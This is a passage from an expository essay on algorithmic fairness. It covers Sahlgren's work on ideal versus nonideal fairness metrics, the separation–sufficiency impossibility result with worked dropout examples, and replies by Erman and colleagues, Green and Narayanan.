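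A simulation cannot settle whether the lender should then do more than its share, because that is a moral question. Sahlgren lists three positions from the philosopher Richard North: when others fail to do their share, one's own duty stays the same, grows to include their share, or is cancelled. Sahlgren does not choose between them, but points to coordination through regulators as one way to keep the burden from falling on whoever is conscientious.

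### Why Sahlgren keeps ideal theory

Sahlgren argues in the paper that there is no sharp line between ideal and nonideal approaches, and he does not reject the standard metrics. He relies on Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska (2012), who separate the theory of ideals, which explains what values such as fairness are and how they relate, from the theory of institutional design, which deals with putting them into practice. They hold that the dispute about ideal theory belongs to institutional design, because only arrangements can be impractical. A theory of design can assume more or less compliance and take in more or fewer facts, so it can be ideal in one respect and nonideal in another.

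Sahlgren applies this distinction to prediction. He assigns defining fairness to the theory of ideals and building fairer systems to institutional design. He places the standard methods towards the ideal end of the design continuum and the six alternatives towards the other end. A lender could combine several of these, for instance by planning a transition on the assumption that its competitors will not cooperate.

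Sahlgren argues for keeping both ideal and nonideal methods because each has a characteristic risk. Ideal methods keep an ambitious goal in view but give little help when it is out of reach. Nonideal methods give usable advice, but a series of sensible compromises may never lead to justice. Sahlgren also corrects Fazelpour and Lipton on two points. First, some researchers only want to explain what fairness is, not to guide a bank's decisions. Second, an account written for an unjust world can be just as vague and leave out just as much as ideal theory. The second correction seems right. Because the metrics only compare groups, they don't flag the judge who refuses everyone parole, and they still wouldn't if they assumed widespread non-compliance.

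Sahlgren gives the lender no rule for choosing between these approaches, saying that the choice depends on one's aims and questions. Sahlgren does recommend testing interventions under several sets of assumptions, which is useful because a measure that reduces a disparity under most assumptions is safer than one that removes it only if everything goes well. But the approaches can be complementary as ways of studying a problem and still support conflicting decisions. A comparison with the current process could favour model A while concern for past injustice favours model B, and the lender can adopt only one.

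### When a fairness metric can guide a decision

Sahlgren was already working on what such a rule would need in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (2023), a short paper for a workshop in Winterthur. The paper treats a metric as a stand-in, F*, for a moral principle, F. The metric is action-guiding if and only if an agent to whom F applies can use F* as a procedure to work out how to comply with F in the situation at hand. The paper derives seven requirements from North's work on principles of justice.

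The full article appeared in *AI and Ethics*, online in 2024 and in the April 2025 issue. In the article, guidance means that an agent can do what a principle requires because they correctly recognise the requirement, so complying by luck does not count. Guidance does not make a principle true, since people can also follow a bad principle.

The article also distinguishes direct from indirect guidance. A doctor is deciding whether to perform a life-saving operation on a patient who refuses it. A code that ranks respect for autonomy above beneficence guides the doctor directly, because it forbids the operation. A code that only describes the best outcome, in which the doctor both respects the refusal and saves the patient, guides indirectly, because it gives the doctor an ideal to aim for without settling what to do.

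Sahlgren now gives nine necessary conditions, five for the principle and four for the person who applies it, and acknowledges that the list may be incomplete. He tests frameworks for fair machine learning against these conditions, using the example of Emily, a developer who must build a fair model for college admissions.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of what makes a model fair or unfair | A formula leaves open which groups or similarities matter |
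| Consistency | The same verdict for identical models | Two users define the groups differently |
| Determinacy | A clear verdict on each model and a ranking | There is no limit for acceptable bias and no rule for trade-offs |
| Scope | A defined range of cases | The framework does not specify when to use which metric |
| Coherence | Demands that fit the facts | No available model can satisfy all the criteria |
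| Constituency | The user knows whether the principle applies to them | Emily cannot tell whether correcting social inequality is her job |
| Comprehension | The user can obtain the necessary information | Law or company policy restricts data on ethnicity |
| Correctness | That information is accurate | Records are incomplete or inconsistent |
| Ability | The user has the necessary skills and resources | The team has no expert on education |

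Sahlgren's research is mostly critical of existing metrics. In the 2023 paper, he argues that a purely formal metric cannot guide anyone without a substantive conception of fairness. The article discusses the practical obstacles in more detail, and several of them would affect the lender too. To check separation, the lender needs to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, but it only has repayment records for people who received loans, and clearer moral views would not supply the missing data.

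Sahlgren thinks better frameworks could remove some of the other failures. Their designers could set a numerical limit for acceptable bias, state which criterion takes priority, and explain where the framework applies. Developers also need training, advice from people who know the field, and lawful access to data for testing. Some judgment would remain, and Sahlgren sees nothing wrong with that.

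The determinacy condition may be too easy to satisfy, though. Sahlgren suggests that a framework could resolve trade-offs by having Emily consult the people affected and then decide. That is often a good procedure, but Emily must still answer the hard question herself, and the people she consults may disagree. A numerical limit, by contrast, gives a clear answer even when the number is badly chosen. Sahlgren can reply that guidance and moral correctness are separate matters, but if they are, the lender needs more than a framework that meets the conditions.

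There is also a technical slip. Both the article and *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* define predictive parity as an equal rate of favourable predictions among people who in fact have the predicted property:

P(Ŷ=1|Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|Y=1, A=1)

Any model that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies this definition, because if the same share of creditworthy people is wrongly refused in each group, the same share is approved. The two criteria could therefore never conflict, yet the article uses them as its main example of a conflict. The argument still holds under the usual definition, which requires favourable predictions to come true equally often in each group.

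Sahlgren does not think that such conflicts make the criteria useless. Few people insist on perfect scores, and a developer may settle for a close approximation. Criteria that nobody can satisfy together today can also give indirect guidance by describing what models should eventually be like. This is of limited help to the lender, because moving from model A to model B improves one score and worsens another. Sahlgren hopes that better technology and a more equal society will make the choice less stark, and a separate 2024 article examines whether that is feasible.

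## Whether fair prediction is impossible: the article of 2024 and the exchange of 2025

Each of the lender's three models met one fairness condition and failed the other two. Better software would not have changed this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved that a model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), the result holds even if the model makes some decisions at random or somebody adjusts its outputs afterwards.

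### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a college uses a model to flag new students who are likely to drop out, and the students fall into two groups of 1,000. In each group, the model flags 80 per cent of those who would drop out (its true positive rate, TPR) and 20 per cent of those who would stay (its false positive rate, FPR). Separation holds because both rates are equal across the groups.

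In the first group, 500 of the 1,000 students would drop out. The model flags 400 of them and 100 of the 500 who would stay, so 80 per cent of its flags are right. In the second group, 200 of the 1,000 students would drop out. The model flags 160 of them and 160 of the 800 who would stay, so 50 per cent of its flags are right. Sufficiency fails, and a tutor who trusts every flag equally will be too confident that flagged students in the second group would drop out.

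The reason is easiest to see in odds. If p is a group's base rate, then among its flagged students:

(would drop out) / (would stay) = p/(1−p) × TPR/FPR

Separation fixes the last factor at 0.8/0.2 = 4 for both groups. The first group starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 4 to 1, while the second starts with 1 to 4 and ends with 1 to 1. If both groups had a base rate of 50 per cent, 400 of 500 flags would be correct in each and the conflict would disappear. The other exception is a perfect model, such as the one in Sahlgren's work on schools, because it satisfies both conditions whatever the base rates.

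The college could instead make its flags equally reliable by raising the threshold for the second group, but its error rates would then differ, as they did with the lender's model A. Medical tests have the same problem. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical prediction, illustrates it with the same error rates and outcome rates of 20 and 30 per cent.

### Weakening a condition, or choosing between them

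Raghavan, who wrote the 2016 proof with two others, surveyed the responses to it in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024). Some researchers relax the conditions until a model can meet them, and others give one condition priority.

Relaxing a condition slightly may not remove the conflict. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that a requirement strictly weaker than calibration still conflicts with separation. In *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) defend a weaker substitute called Spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest forecasts for that group. If the college's model gave every flagged student a 65 per cent risk and everyone else 10 per cent, it would satisfy Spanning, because the groups' base rates of 50 and 20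 per cent both lie in that range. But 65 per cent would be too low for flagged students in the first group and too high for those in the second, so the tutor's problem would remain.

Prioritizing one condition means accepting violations of the other, as the COMPAS dispute showed. US law also limits the choice, because setting a higher risk threshold for black defendants would often count as unlawful unequal treatment.

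### Sahlgren's argument from feasibility

Both of these responses take the groups' base rates as given. In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in December 2024, Sahlgren asks whether base rates must be taken as given. Sahlgren traces the conflicting conclusions about whether fair prediction is possible to three underlying disagreements, then examines in what sense fairness, defined as meeting both conditions together, is impossible.

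The argument uses the concept of feasibility from political philosophy. Something is feasible if people could plausibly bring it about, a stricter test than logical possibility. Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in their reply to the article, *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (2025), that Sahlgren relies mainly on a distinction between hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible, while soft constraints, such as institutions, money, culture and motivation, only make it less likely and can change. For example, if a fair distribution of resources needs higher taxes, people may evade them. How much this damages the ideal depends on whether evasion is permanent or a government can reduce it.

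The theorem is a hard constraint, since no error-prone model can meet both conditions for groups with unequal base rates. But the unequal base rates themselves, such as half of one group dropping out and a fifth of the other, result from soft constraints rather than laws of logic or nature. Erman and colleagues read Sahlgren as seeing room for change here. They add that Sahlgren does not discuss the other exception, perfect prediction, presumably because hardly any real application could achieve it.

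Sahlgren then makes two suggestions, as Erman and colleagues summarise them. The first is to build models for particular local settings instead of general ones, because equal base rates are easier to reach, or at least approach, in a restricted population. The second is to ask what could become feasible later ("diachronic" feasibility) as well as what is feasible now ("synchronic" feasibility), because with time and the right technical and political measures, people can change the social conditions that produce the data. Sahlgren calls this case "cautiously optimistic" and places the responsibility on collective efforts to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions.

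For the college, such an effort might mean better preparation at school, cheaper housing and grants for students who now work at night. The table shows what happens if these measures gradually reduce dropout in the first group while the second group and the model's error rates stay the same.

| Base rate, first group | Students flagged | Flagged correctly | Share of flags that are right | Gap to second group |
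|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 30 points |
| 40% | 440 | 320 | 73% | 23 points |
| 30% | 380 | 240 | 63% | 13 points |
| 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% | 0 points |

The college comes closer to sufficiency at every step while keeping separation, which no adjustment of the model could have achieved. Oddly, its flags for the first group become less reliable. That hardly matters, because the real goal is to keep students enrolled, and 300 fewer drop out.

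The metric also does not depend on how the base rates become equal. If dropout in the second group rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the model would satisfy both conditions just as well, with 300 more students dropping out. So Sahlgren's argument needs a further premise, that the change should improve the position of the worse-off group. Sahlgren's emphasis on eliminating inequalities suggests this premise, but it comes from a view about justice and not from the two conditions. Equal base rates also do not guarantee that a model meets both conditions, because it could still make more mistakes about one group than about the other.

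The college's decisions can also change the base rates. Tutoring may make flagged students less likely to drop out, or the flag may discourage them and make them more likely to leave. The original proofs assume that differences in behaviour stay fixed whatever the algorithm decides, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops that assumption.

### The reply by Erman, Furendal and Möller

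Erman, Furendal and Möller welcome the use of feasibility in this debate because it can stop developers from pursuing goals that cannot be achieved together. But they object in their abstract that Sahlgren says little about the general benefits of using feasibility, or about how it helps anyone judge whether a decision is fair. They conclude that feasibility has an important but limited role.

They first question how much success in a narrow setting would show, since even very demanding ideals are easy to meet if the domain is small enough. They also ask when equal base rates matter at all. A gap between men and women seems important, but a gap between people with different shoe sizes perhaps does not. If the gap persists, Sahlgren's argument does not settle whether the college should stop using the model or what the second-best option would be.

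This objection is serious because the college could equalise its dropout rates by admitting only the strongest applicants from the first group. Its model could then satisfy both conditions, but the inequality would have moved to admissions. Sahlgren can answer that the proposal is to remove inequalities, not to avoid them through selective admissions. Even so, equal base rates within one institution are weak evidence of wider fairness.

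Erman and colleagues' second point is that soft constraints make fairness a matter of degree. The gaps in the table get smaller and presumably harder to achieve, but there is no row at which fairness becomes feasible. They argue that society may sometimes do better to accept some inequality in base rates so that it can use a model more widely, or to accept less fairness now for the sake of more later. Only moral argument about the particular case can settle such trade-offs. They also warn that limiting principles to what seems feasible can make them too conservative, since people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote. This warning seems to support Sahlgren as much as it challenges the 2024 article, because looking beyond the present helps people see that such changes are possible.

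Their point about time is stronger. "Diachronic" could refer to next year's data or to a distant future, and the two call for very different plans. The college might cut dropout by a few points within a year through grants, while closing the gap between the schools its students come from could take a generation. Meanwhile, every new class gets a model that violates one of the conditions. Transitional fairness, one of the approaches Sahlgren described earlier that year, at least addresses who carries the burden during that time. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* goes further and treats the path itself as open to moral judgment, including how it unfolds over time and how robust it is. On that view, two colleges that both reach 20 per cent could still differ in fairness if one of them got there by giving up on ten years of students.

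Their last objection is that feasibility is not enough to decide between principles. A college's ability to satisfy both conditions does not show that it should aim for them. Erman and colleagues therefore sketch two further constraints. Under the functional constraint, a principle must suit what it is supposed to regulate. Merit may deserve more weight in appointing a professor than in choosing who will lead a family business, so a fair hiring model for one could be wrong for the other. Under the fitness constraint, a principle must be consistent with the other values and facts that its defenders accept. They must resolve any tension by giving something up or showing that the tension is only apparent.

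Sahlgren could grant most of this, since the question in 2024 was whether people can satisfy two given conditions, not whether those conditions are the right ones. But then the answer to the title's question is narrower than the title suggests. Satisfying both statistical conditions becomes feasible, but whether that counts as fairness is still open. The critics' framework does not settle this either, because it lists considerations without ranking them, and the critics repeatedly leave hard cases to "case-by-case" analysis.

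Sahlgren answered the critics in the same journal in March 2025 with *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness*, a four-page paper with no abstract. It cites Ingrid Robeyns's 2008 essay on the uses of ideal theory.

### Reforming what surrounds the decision

Two years before Sahlgren's article, Green (2022), then at the University of Michigan, argued in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the solution lies outside the model. He holds that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers study the moment of decision in isolation. What he calls "formal algorithmic fairness" concerns whether a system treats people alike at that moment. His "substantive algorithmic fairness" also covers why the groups differ and what happens to the people who get an unfavourable decision.

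Green makes the same point about courts that Sahlgren had made about schools, that a perfect model can leave an injustice in place. Courts using a flawless risk score would jail a larger share of black defendants before trial, because discrimination has created conditions in which they are in fact more likely to reoffend. This supports Sahlgren's decision to focus on base rates.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces the differences between groups before anyone makes a prediction, for instance through better access to education, welfare and housing. This is close to Sahlgren's proposal. The "structural response" reduces the harm an unfavourable decision does. For example, courts could detain fewer defendants and offer more of them support, whatever their scores. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours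 and non-violent felonies without observing any rise in reoffending.

The structural response also addresses what a flag leads to, which the argument from feasibility does not. In the college's second group, the model wrongly flags 160 students. They lose little if a flag leads to an offer of tutoring, but the same error does real damage if they lose a scholarship. This year, the college can change what a flag leads to, even if equal base rates are decades away. Strictly speaking, though, only the relational response escapes the impossibility result, by creating one of its exceptions. Lower stakes make the conflict less harmful but do not remove it, as Green acknowledges in his more careful formulations.

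Green also considers feasibility. Borrowing from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, he suggests that reformers list desirable changes, ask which would work, and then ask which could win enough support. Many changes will fail the last test in the short term. Green treats the lack of a fixed plan as a strength, because reformers can choose whatever is achievable where they are. Erman and colleagues are more concerned about political obstacles. They point out that even technically and economically feasible reforms meet conflicting interests and ideological disagreement, and that philosophers tend to overlook these obstacles when they treat political feasibility as the sum of what individuals can do.

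### Whether the question is the right one

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, doubts that the debate is about the right thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, he argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people affected, and that the statistics of one component are weak evidence of how that system treats people.

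Hiring software is one of the chapter's main examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the same candidate a much higher score. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still demean applicants by making them perform for a machine.

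If both groups in the college example have a base rate of 20 per cent and the college replaces its model with a coin toss, it flags 500 students in each group, 100 of them correctly. Error rates are equal and a flag is right 20 per cent of the time in both groups, so the college satisfies separation and sufficiency without using any information about its students. Sahlgren's argument shows how people might make the two conditions compatible, but meeting them is not enough for a good decision.

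Narayanan would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", asking how institutions should set goals, divide work between people and software, and handle appeals. Some of the worst harms come from missing safeguards, as in the Netherlands, where a system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud and the resulting scandal brought down the government. Other cases raise political questions. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan thinks no fairness metric can settle how far a company must make up for a history of segregation, and would leave that to democratic politics.

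"Category error" may be too strong a term. Narayanan accepts that metrics can serve as diagnostics, and a wide gap in error rates is often the first sign that something is wrong. He also credits the fairness movement with some corrections, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening program that was biased against women. Sahlgren also argued in the work on schools that metrics leave out much of what matters, and the remedy in the 2024 article is collective action. They differ mainly in that Sahlgren treats meeting both conditions as a goal worth making feasible, while Narayanan thinks that no metric should serve as a constraint to satisfy.

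Evidence from Kentucky supports Narayanan here. When the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black ones. Within any one county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. That difference could have remained even if base rates had been equal and the model had met both conditions.
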